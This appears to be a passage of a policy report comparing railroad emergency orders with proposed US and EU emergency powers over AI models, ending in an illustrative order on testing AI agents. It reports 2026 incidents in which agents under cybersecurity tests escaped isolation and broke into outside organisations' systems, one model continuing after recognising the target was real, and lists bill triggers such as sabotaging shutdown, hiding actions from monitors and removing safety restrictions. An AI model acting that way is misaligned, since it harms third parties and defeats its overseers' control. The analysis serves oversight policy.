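FRA gave a single total for a period that included about ten months under the order, so it's impossible to tell from the figures whether the accident rate changed. Separate totals might not have helped either. At five accidents a month, about 50 would be expected in ten months, and chance alone could easily move that number by seven either way, so a real drop of one-fifth would be hard to distinguish from chance.

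Most of these accidents were also far smaller than the one the order aimed to prevent. In the rule, FRA described 13 serious US accidents involving oil, ethanol and other dangerous cargo, and acknowledged that none began with a parked train rolling away. If, without the order, a disaster like Lac-Mégantic happened in the US once every 20 years on average, there would be about an even chance of seeing none in the 13 years since 2013.

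Counting the defects that inspectors find doesn't show whether the orders improved safety, because the count depends on where inspectors look. Before Emergency Order 24, recorded violations for mishandled switches and similar errors rose from 319 in 2000 to 2,954 in 2004. Accidents from the same errors rose from 370 a year to 640 between 1997 and 2004. (FRA called this a 42 percent increase, but it is 73 percent.) Unless many violations are harmless, they can't have become nine times as common while accidents rose so much less, so inspectors were probably looking harder. If securement defects rose after 2013, that could also mean either worse practice or closer inspection.

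Canada counts uncontrolled movements directly and recorded 37 in 2023 and 43 in 2024, according to Trains' *TSB of Canada releases final statistics on rail accidents for 2024*. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of six. The Canadian board added these movements to its Watchlist of key safety issues in 2020, and Progressive Railroading, a trade magazine, reports that it has since removed them. The removal suggests the board was satisfied with the response, but it does not show that the 2013 directive was responsible.

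Other accidents have also been falling. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2026) received reports of 831 rail accidents in 2025, compared with a ten-year average of 1,007. A drop in runaways would therefore be evidence that the parking rules worked only if runaways had fallen faster than accidents in general. Deaths are an even worse measure, because 53 of the 71 people killed in 2025 were trespassers.

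The 2013 measures did not cover the deadliest Canadian runaway since Lac-Mégantic. On February 4, 2019, a Canadian Pacific grain train made an emergency stop on a steep mountain grade near Field, British Columbia. It stood in extreme cold for about three hours with no hand brakes set while air leaked from its air brakes. Soon after a relief crew took over, the train began to roll. It derailed at about 53 mph, killing all three crew members. Within days, Transport Canada ordered crews to set hand brakes after an emergency stop on a mountain grade.

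The 2013 rules dealt mainly with unattended trains and dangerous goods, so the Field accident doesn't count as a failure to follow them. But both accidents happened because air brakes slowly lost their hold on a slope where too few hand brakes were set. In 2013, regulators in both countries wrote rules for the kind of train that had just run away, and did not look for other situations in which leaking air brakes could be the only thing holding a train.

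### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Railroads carried 485,384 carloads of crude oil in 2013. Traffic peaked in 2014 and had fallen by more than half by 2017, as oil prices dropped and new pipelines opened. With fewer oil trains being parked, the number of runaways should have fallen even if crews had changed nothing.

Other safety changes also overlapped with the order. PHMSA's rule on tank cars and train speeds came out three months before the securement rule, and railroads were installing positive train control in the same years. Many railroads had tightened their parking rules in July 2013, before the order, and would presumably have kept some of those changes without it.

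Timing also makes the orders' effect hard to judge, because regulators issue them after a bad run of accidents. Any bad run is partly chance, so accidents would usually fall afterward even without an order. This applies especially to Emergency Order 24, which followed five accidents in ten weeks.

A researcher could try to get around these problems by comparing trains just above the order's threshold of 20 cars with trains just below it. Both groups would have had the same traffic, weather and inspections. But railroads could apply their new procedures to smaller trains too, and there would be very few runaways in either group.

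The best reason to think Emergency Order 28 made trains safer is the engineering evidence. Investigators worked out why the train at Nantes rolled away, and several of the order's requirements would have made each step in that sequence less likely. This evidence supports the order's requirements, but not any estimate of how many accidents they prevented.

### The tank cars the department did not ban

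The U.S. Department of Transportation has sometimes issued advice instead of an order on the more important part of a problem. In May 2014, it ordered railroads to notify states about Bakken oil trains but only advised shippers to avoid older DOT-111 tank cars. Notification helps firefighters prepare, but stronger cars might prevent leaks.

In July 2014 two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and ForestEthics, petitioned the Secretary for an emergency order banning the older cars from carrying Bakken crude. The department refused in November, mainly because it was already writing a rule to phase out the cars and had taken other interim steps. The groups replied that a phase-out would leave the cars in use for years, even though the department had called the oil trains an imminent hazard. They challenged the refusal in a federal appeals court.

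The groups had a good argument about the statute. Under the imminent-hazard test, a proceeding already under way justifies waiting only if it will end soon. This one did end soon, in May 2015, but the final rule and a law that Congress passed later that year let DOT-111 cars without jackets carry crude oil until January 2018.

Canada moved faster than the United States. In April 2014 it ordered the weakest DOT-111 cars, about 5,000, out of dangerous-goods service within 30 days. In 2016 it brought forward its ban on carrying crude oil in any DOT-111 car to November of that year, 14 months before the American deadline.

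The practical case for a ban was less certain. Shippers did not have enough newer cars to replace the old ones at once, and some oil might have moved to trucks, which also have accidents. Newer cars without jackets also performed badly, as at Mount Carbon and Galena. A ban would probably have reduced spills somewhat, but the department could reasonably doubt that it would have prevented the worst fires. A narrower order covering only the weakest cars, like Canada's first step, would have been easier to defend than either a full ban or no order.

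### The voluntary agreement of February 2014

In a February 2014 agreement with the department on crude-oil trains, the major railroads promised to reduce speeds in big cities, inspect track more often, use brakes that work faster along the train, install more trackside detectors for overheated wheel bearings and help pay for firefighter training.

The agreement came about five weeks after the Secretary met industry executives in January. It also included spending on training, which an emergency order limited to "restrictions and prohibitions" could not easily have required. But it had no penalty for violations, bound only the railroads that signed it, and covered only crude oil. FRA made the speed limit binding 14 months later in Emergency Order 30.

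The Lynchburg derailment happened two months after the agreement, when a rail broke suddenly under the train. One accident does not show that the extra inspections were useless, because no inspection finds every defect and nobody can count how many oil train derailments the inspections prevented.

### East Palestine

On February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. Three days later, responders deliberately released and burned vinyl chloride from five tank cars, and nearby residents had to leave their homes. About 20 miles before the derailment site, a trackside detector had measured the bearing at 103°F above the air temperature, which was below the railroad's threshold for stopping a train. The next detector measured a difference of 253°F, but too late to prevent the derailment.

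No federal rule set how far apart these detectors had to be or at what reading a railroad had to stop a train. On February 28, FRA published a safety advisory recommending that railroads review their detectors, thresholds and procedures. The advisory took 25 days, about as long as Emergency Order 28, so speed alone does not explain why FRA chose an advisory. Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg urged the railroads to act without waiting for new rules and asked Congress to raise the maximum fines. The Environmental Protection Agency used a different law to order one company, Norfolk Southern, to clean up the site.

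FRA had reasons to be cautious about issuing an order. Stopping trains at lower bearing temperatures would have caused many false alarms, and investigators did not issue their final report until June 2024. But FRA could have ordered every railroad to report its detector spacing and thresholds within a few weeks, which would have cost little and shown FRA how widespread the problem was.

Rail unions and some members of Congress argued that voluntary measures were not enough, and a bill to require rules on detectors stalled. The railroads promised to add detectors. They were slower to join a federal system that FRA had been developing since 2005 to let workers report near misses without punishment. The seven largest railroads agreed to join in March 2023, but a year later only two had, both with limited pilot programs.

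### Known hazards without an order

Some hazards have lasted for decades without an order or a rule. After a 1980 derailment in Muldraugh, Kentucky, the NTSB asked FRA to limit how worn a rail can become before a railroad has to replace it. FRA has set no such limit, according to The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*, which reports an analysis by the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism at the University of Maryland. In 2021 an Amtrak train derailed on worn track near Joplin, Montana, and three passengers died. The NTSB found that its recommended limits would have required BNSF, the track's owner, to replace that rail. BNSF says it inspects its track more than federal rules require.

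The railroad emergency power does not require a hazard to be imminent, so after Joplin, FRA could probably have ordered railroads to measure their most worn rail on passenger routes. It may have considered such a slow-developing hazard a matter for rulemaking, which would have been reasonable if a rule had followed.

The Howard Center also found that FRA had fully carried out only 5 of the 81 recommendations it received from the NTSB from 2015 through 2024, the lowest rate in the department. FRA replied that it was acting or planning to act on more than 70 percent of its 102 open recommendations, and that the rest were mostly infeasible or already covered by existing rules. The Howard Center's count somewhat overstates the neglect, because rules take years to make and FRA had little time to turn the most recent recommendations into rules.

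FRA and PHMSA were both still using advisories in 2026. One FRA advisory, reported in Progressive Railroading's *FRA issues safety advisory on use of PTC restricted speed mode*, covers a positive train control setting for trains moving slowly enough to stop short of an obstacle. PHMSA's advisories cover repair sleeves and plastic gas fittings. An advisory may be the right choice for hazards like these, but FRA's experience in 2005 is a good reason to check after six months whether companies are still following it.

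## Which AI proposals would allow emergency orders, and whom could they bind?

Two bills in Congress would let a cabinet secretary restrict an AI model before its developer has had a hearing. As drafted in July 2026, neither would let one order bind every developer whose models pose the same hazard. The US government and the European Commission already have some power over AI models, and the Commerce Department used its power against one company's models in June 2026.

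### What Commerce did to Anthropic's models

In June the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, new models from the frontier developer Anthropic, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Commerce normally controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law exempts the department from the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements for public comment and hearings and from its judicial review provisions. If Commerce relied on the 2018 law in June, Anthropic had no right to a hearing before the controls took effect. A company can ask an Under Secretary of Commerce to reconsider many export decisions, but a decision remains in effect in the meantime unless the Under Secretary grants a stay.

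Commerce can use export law to restrict one company or all of them. In August 2022 it told the chipmaker Nvidia by letter that certain sales to China would need a license. In January 2025 it published a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most capable closed models, whichever company had trained them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Commerce announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. It still issues general rules at short notice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on November 16 Commerce issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through overseas data centers.

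Export law is probably the closest thing the US government has to an industry-wide emergency power over AI, but it is a poor substitute. It covers exports and the release of controlled technology to foreign citizens, so it does not directly address an American-held model that is dangerous to Americans. It also lacks the limits that Congress wrote into the transport powers.

### The European Commission's power

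Under Article 93 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where "necessary and appropriate". Although the article calls this a request, a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power was due to become enforceable on August 2, 2026.

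The act borrows its hearing rules from EU product-safety law. The provider normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before the Commission acts. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the provider must get a hearing as soon as possible afterward. PHMSA's corrective action orders work in much the same way.

The power applies to "the model", so if five providers' models had the same hazard, the Commission would have to address each model separately. The article doesn't stop it from approaching all five providers at once, but it would need grounds for each request. It may also first open a "structured dialogue" with a provider, which could end in commitments that the Commission makes binding.

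### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. They cited two recent episodes that showed the need for it: the Commerce controls on Anthropic and the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether to issue an order, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

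- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- it conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by removing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights

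Only the second kind requires any harm, so a model that hid a harmless action from its monitor could trigger the power. The threshold is low in that respect, but it is higher than the transport tests because something must already have happened. Homeland Security could not act on a risk alone, however well documented, whereas FRA could act on the practice of leaving oil trains unattended before any such train had run away in the United States.

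The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which means deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave. The Hugging Face break-in began in such a test, so Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the power. That is probably right, but the government could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment" and agents that have broken into another company's systems have left that environment. Another obstacle is that the bill covers companies that offer the technology to third parties, and one of the models in the test was unreleased.

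A company is covered if training the system took more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices, and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A business that builds its product on someone else's model can also qualify. The Secretary would revise these definitions by rule every year.

The order may require any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. That could mean cutting off particular accounts, ending all user access, or shutting the system down. The company must also preserve the weights and the system's operating data, and tell its users what to expect.

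The company has 48 hours to petition for reconsideration, and the Secretary then has five days to answer. If the Secretary does not answer, the bill treats the petition as denied, whereas pipeline law has the opposite default. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no end date for an order and no test for lifting it, which makes a default that favors the government more serious.

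A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing on the fine. At that maximum, a company at the $500 million threshold would lose a year's revenue from the technology in 25 days. Fines for a related series of pipeline violations are capped at about $2.7 million in total.

### Who is "the covered entity at issue"?

The Secretary "may order the covered entity at issue" to act. Those words do not allow an industry-wide order.

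The strongest argument against that reading is a general rule for interpreting federal statutes, under which singular words include the plural unless the context indicates otherwise. "Entity" could then mean "entities", and an order might cover two companies involved in the same incident, such as a developer and a cloud company that ran its model for customers. But the words "at issue" still tie the order to the incident. A third company whose model had the same flaw but had not yet caused trouble would not be at issue in any ordinary sense.

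Suppose five developers rely on the same monitoring software, and a defect in it lets one developer's system cause $150 million in damage. Homeland Security could shut down that system the same day, but it could not order the other four developers to switch off the software, check for the defect or limit what their systems do. It could write to them, as FRA wrote to other railroads after the Metro-North derailment, but they could decline to act.

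The Secretary could issue separate orders to the other four companies only if each had also had an incident. That might not be rare, because concealment counts as an incident even if it causes no harm. The department would still need evidence about each company.

The bill contains an industry-wide requirement, but it is an ordinary rule. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to require every covered company to maintain the technical ability to stop its systems. The government could order a company to use that ability only after an incident involving that company.

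### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, contains a much more detailed emergency power. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. The *FRONTIER Act* would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need that official's agreement.

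The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

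The bill sets a lower standard for "imminent" than pipeline law does. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which covers a risk that exists now even if the harm is some way off. A model that could give real help to someone making a biological weapon might qualify today even if nobody was likely to finish the weapon for two years. Commerce would not have to consider whether the harm might come before a formal proceeding could end.

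No incident has to happen first, and the order can cover training and internal use as well as products on sale. An order could therefore cover the unreleased model in the Hugging Face test if Commerce found a risk of harm on the required scale.

The bill covers any company that has started training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its revenue thresholds apply to other duties, such as publishing a safety framework, so a start-up with little revenue and a model this large could receive an order under this bill but not under the Kill Switch Act.

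### Provisional and final orders

Commerce would begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, Commerce would have to notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the risk is too imminent. The following timeline assumes the developer waits until the last day to ask for a hearing.

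| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Commerce serves the provisional order, which takes effect |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to apply for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for Commerce to hold the hearing and decide |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless Commerce has replaced it with a final order |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless Commerce makes a new finding and renews it |

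A developer that applies on the first day is due a decision by day 31, and the provisional order lapses a week after the decision unless a final order replaces it. If Commerce misses its 30-day deadline, it can still decide the application and issue a final order while the provisional order is in force. If it has not decided by day 45, the provisional order lapses and Commerce can no longer replace it with a final one.

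At the hearing, Commerce must hand over everything it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The order must also state what would lead Commerce to lift it. FRA never gave the Louisville and Nashville Railroad such a statement in 1979.

Judicial review is the weakest protection. Courts could not review a provisional order until Commerce issued a final one, except on a claim that the law is unconstitutional. If Commerce let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, a court might never rule on whether it was justified. A company whose new model has a commercial life of several months would lose a substantial part of that time.

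Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. Anyone who did so willfully could face up to 10 years in prison.

### Could a FRONTIER Act order bind every developer?

An order under the FRONTIER Act must "identify the frontier developer subject to the order and the frontier model or models" it covers. Because the drafters included the plural for models but not for developers, the argument that the singular includes the plural is weaker here than in the Kill Switch Act. The finding also concerns one developer's conduct. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, likewise describes a power to suspend or restrict "a frontier developer's" activities.

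An order could still affect other companies. It binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them. A cloud company that kept running the model for the developer would probably be in that last group, but a competitor with its own model would not.

Unless Commerce says otherwise, the order also applies to any version of the model with modified weights, and to later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. This would matter most for a developer that had published its weights. Hundreds of companies might have built products on them, and the order would apply to all those models. But the list of people an order binds does not mention independent companies that modified the weights. It is unclear whether Commerce could penalize one that had never dealt with the developer, and the drafters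 should clarify this.

The bill could therefore deal fairly well with a hazard that spreads from one model to its descendants. It has no similar provision for a hazard that arises when several developers independently make the same mistake, as companies did with hand brakes and crude-oil testing.

Commerce could send each developer its own order on the same day, and the bill does not forbid identical orders. This is practical because Commerce could issue provisional orders without a technical assessment. But each order must describe "with reasonable particularity" the acts or circumstances that create the risk, and each developer could demand a separate hearing. An agency could manage separate orders and hearings for five developers, but FRA could not have done so for the 655 railroads it counted in 2013.

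A less prominent provision comes closer to an industry-wide measure. At any time, the Under Secretary could require a "very large" developer to undergo an extra assessment by an independent organization licensed by Commerce. Very large developers have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. One permitted reason is to monitor significant changes in risk, "including after a critical safety incident". The text does not clearly limit this to the developer that had the incident. Commerce could probably require every very large developer to check for the same fault, with a penalty of $1 million a day for not complying, and then send emergency orders to those that had it. This would resemble ordering every railroad to survey its curves after Metro-North.

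### A clause that would rule out other orders

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency power the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could limit a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would authorize such a limit unless it expressly referred to the Act's emergency section. A developer could sue to block any order that broke this rule.

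This would make export controls unenforceable if Commerce again imposed them, as it did in June, because it thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could argue that it was acting on other grounds, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, and a court would have to decide whether imminent catastrophic risk was a "substantial part" of the reason.

The clause would also conflict with the Kill Switch Act, which does not mention the FRONTIER Act. If Congress passed both as introduced, Homeland Security might be unable to use its new power in the most dangerous cases. It could still act on smaller incidents, such as a model that ignored a shutdown instruction without putting many people at risk.

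The clause would stop a future administration from adapting export law, or some other general statute, to bind every developer in an emergency of this kind, an option that is partly open today. That protects developers from improvised orders with no hearing, which is a good reason to have the clause. But it would also make the singular "developer" in the emergency power matter much more.

### The powers compared

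| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | European Commission |
| Trigger | A listed incident has occurred outside testing | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Restriction is necessary and appropriate |
| Who is covered | Companies with systems over $100 million in computing and $500 million in yearly revenue from them | Developers training models above 10²⁶ operations | Providers of general-purpose models |
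| What the order can do | Cut off users or shut the system down | Suspend or restrict training, release or internal use | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Hearing | Afterward, on a petition within 48 hours | Before, unless too urgent; full hearing afterward | Before, unless too urgent |
| How long it lasts | No limit stated | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No limit stated |
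| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and prison for willful violations | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| One order for every developer with the hazard | No | No | No; each model separately |

To work like the pipeline power, either AI bill would need to base emergency orders on a finding about an unsafe condition or practice, instead of one company's incident or model, and to allow orders that address developers as a class.

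### The SAFE AI Act outline and California

On November 19, 2026, Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of a third bill, the SAFE AI Act. The outline has no operative wording, and in both July bills a word or two determined whom an emergency order could bind. Under the SAFE AI Act, that will depend on whether the bill requires a finding about a named company or about a hazard.

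California published its own recommendations on November 18. They are not binding, and a state official would need statutory authority to order a developer to do anything. The state's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and all the developers it covers to report serious incidents, but it does not let an official stop a model.

The FRONTIER Act would probably leave California free to create such a power. Its exclusivity clause restricts only federal officials. A separate section bars states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. Emergency orders are not on that list, though an order requiring developers to report something to the state might be barred. A state legislature could therefore create the industry-wide power that both federal bills lack, covering companies that operate in its state.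 Developers would presumably challenge it in court.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Neither federal bill had become law. The Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

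The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a House Democrat, asked for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. According to her November 19 summary, the new version would let stricter state laws survive. Lau and colleagues also list wider incident reporting and new audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build their successors. None of these changes would alter whom an emergency order binds, but the full text was still unpublished on November 29 (Broadband Breakfast 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*).

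Both bills expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate in November. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects pressure for legislation on frontier models but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

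## What would an industry-wide emergency order to AI developers say?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each reported that AI agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems during tests. An AI agent is a model that can act on a computer, for example by running programs. The developers were using the tests to measure how well their models could attack computers, partly to decide what safeguards the models needed before release.

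When several companies have the same kind of failure within a few months, a regulator has to consider an industry-wide order. The draft order below is an illustration modeled on Emergency Order 28. Nobody has proposed it, and no US statute clearly allows it.

### The 2026 test incidents

In the most serious case, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that the company meant to keep off the internet gained access to it. Starting July 11, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems and obtained some private data, and they also used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI traced it to its own test, and it said so publicly the next day.

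The announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs, out of 141,006, in which a Claude model broke into real systems. The runs affected three organizations, and the two that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins. Irregular, an outside testing firm, ran the test environment, which had a live internet connection that neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew about.

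Irregular's tests for the other three developers had the same fault. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told them in late July and that they made their cases public separately. It dates the incidents to May, although Anthropic traced its earliest incident to April.

| Developer | Who ran the test | Whose systems the agents broke into | Public since |
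|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face, and accounts on four other services | July 21 |
| Anthropic | Irregular | Three organizations | July 30 |
| OpenAI | Irregular | A real website with the same name as the fictional target | August 4 |
| Meta | Irregular | One company | August 5 |
| Google | Irregular | Three companies | September 18 |

Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). Google said its model stopped in all three instances, according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing*. Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident.

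Irregular left a connection open by mistake, while OpenAI's agents found a way out of an environment that the company had tested. In both cases, the isolation failed and nobody stopped the agents in time.

### The finding of a hazard

Suppose Congress had given the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power worded like the one for railroads, and the Secretary had used it on August 17, 2026. That is 27 days after OpenAI's announcement, the same time FRA took to issue its emergency order after the Lac-Mégantic disaster. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reported cases, but Google had not.

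> 1. Companies are testing AI agents that can attack computer systems. They are not checking that the test environment is closed, and no one who could stop the agents is watching. This practice creates an emergency situation involving a hazard of serious harm to people and organizations outside the tests.

FRA based its finding on an existing brake rule, inspectors who enforced it, and thousands of recorded defects. An AI regulator would have none of these. Without a federal rule on how to isolate a test, an inspector would have nothing to record as a defect.

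Companies' own searches could partly replace inspections. Anthropic found intrusions in six of the 141,006 runs it searched, or about one in 23,500. That is nearly five times the release rate FRA reported for hazardous rail shipments, although a chemical release can kill and these intrusions hurt nobody. Unlike FRA's defect count, Anthropic's figure has a denominator, but it covers only one company, which chose which runs to search.

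A transport safety board decides for itself how far back to look, but outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had limited access. OpenAI invited two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the attack but asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's staff had first seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, weeks before that period.

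The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, is closer to an inspector. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in July the Institute recorded 19 actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models against real people and organizations. But the Institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so its test provides little evidence about faulty isolation.

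The companies would probably object that this was one supplier's mistake and that the supplier had fixed it. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the firm solved the problem the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a briefing by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. If the finding were based on Irregular's open connection, the emergency would have ended before the order came out.

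The draft therefore relies on the evidence of missing checks, which is stronger. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connections beforehand and watching the tests live would have helped reveal the fault sooner. OpenAI had software for monitoring its agents' reasoning but did not run it on the tests that led to the attack. Google and Meta learned of their cases from Irregular. OpenAI took eight days to notice the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic's earliest case went unnoticed for about three months.

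The harm is harder to establish. The railroad statute does not count damage to property, so a copy of it would not cover stolen passwords. Even with wider wording, the Secretary would have to argue from what might have happened. FRA could point to a destroyed town center, while the worst of Anthropic's three incidents exposed credentials and several hundred rows of a company's data.

The evidence from the models' behavior is also mixed. Google's stopped, and so did the newest of the three Claude models once there were signs that its target was real. The oldest Claude model continued in all four of its runs after recognizing that the system was real. The evidence as a whole supports a finding about agents that companies test with their usual safeguards switched off, but not one about AI agents in general.

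### Which companies and which tests

> 2. This order binds every company that has trained an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and every company that tests such a model on the developer's behalf. It applies whenever an agent built on the model can run programs and either is assigned to break into computer systems or lacks the safeguards the developer gives its customers.

FRA could address its order to "each railroad" because it already regulated the railroads and knew who they were. No US agency keeps an equivalent list of companies that test AI agents. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on August 7 Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected any other clients, so the Secretary could not have worked out the list from Irregular, the company best placed to supply it.

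The bills in Congress draw the line by computing power or revenue. A third option is to look at what a company does.

| Way to define the class | Who it would wrongly leave out | Who it would wrongly include |
|---|---|---|
| Computing: more than 10²⁶ operations in training | Testing firms, and companies that build agents on someone else's model | Developers of large models that run no risky tests |
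| Revenue: more than $500 million a year from AI | Testing firms, and well-funded developers with few sales | Large companies whose AI products cannot run programs |
| Activity: setting agents to break into systems | Companies whose agents get out during other work | University courses and small security firms that use weak models |

Neither a computing nor a revenue threshold would be likely to cover Irregular, which tests other companies' models, although four of the five cases in the table of incidents had its environment in common. Irregular has about 35 employees, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*.

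An activity test that covered only hacking tests would leave a different gap. It would have missed an early warning on May 26, when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission, during training and weeks before the test that led to the Hugging Face incident. The draft closes this gap by including agents that lack their usual safeguards, but this also brings in a great deal of harmless research. Emergency Order 28 had a similar problem with its duties for trains that carried no dangerous cargo. A court would be most likely to strike down the part of the draft that covers agents without their usual safeguards.

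Irregular is based in Tel Aviv, so a US order might not bind it directly. The Secretary could instead forbid developers to give a model to any tester that does not follow the order. That would be awkward for the UK's AI Security Institute, because a US official would be setting conditions for a British government test.

### No unattended test without a plan

> 3. No company may leave a covered test unattended until it has a written plan that identifies which tests may run unattended and explains why each is safe. A test is unattended when no qualified person can see what the agent is doing and stop it promptly. The company must notify the Secretary before using the plan and must produce it on request.

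The definition of "unattended" comes from the brake rule, which applied the word to equipment whose brakes a qualified person could not readily control. That rule also required the hand brakes to hold the train with the air brakes released, which gave FRA a standard for judging a railroad's plan. An AI regulator would have no such standard. It could reject a plan that gave no reasons, but would struggle to show that a detailed plan was wrong.

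The default is also more expensive than it was for trains. If each of Anthropic's 141,006 runs had lasted an hour (an invented length), having one person watch each run would have taken 70 people a full year. Most plans would therefore rely on software that monitors the agents and alerts a person on call.

OpenAI has adopted something like this. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it improved its monitoring.

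The clause could also do harm. Hacking tests are a safety measure because they let a developer learn what a model can do before customers get it. If the order makes testing expensive but does not restrict releases, a company in a hurry may test less. FRA did not face this problem because parking a train is not a safety measure. The Secretary could add a ban on releasing untested models, but that would go beyond the hazard in the finding.

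### Checking that the environment is closed

> 4. A qualified person must try to reach an outside system from every machine the agent can use. The person must do this before a covered test starts, after any change to the test environment, and every seven days during the test. If an attempt succeeds, the test may not start or continue.

This clause is so specific because the crude-oil testing order of 2014 imposed a vague testing duty, which the Secretary replaced after nine days. An order that required "adequate isolation" would have the same problem, since Irregular was still writing its recommendations on safe isolation in August.

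A company can say yes or no when asked whether a machine can reach the internet. But the seven-day interval is a guess, and a poor choice could interrupt long tests for no benefit. The Secretary could have caught such a mistake by spending an afternoon phoning the largest developers and reading them the clause.

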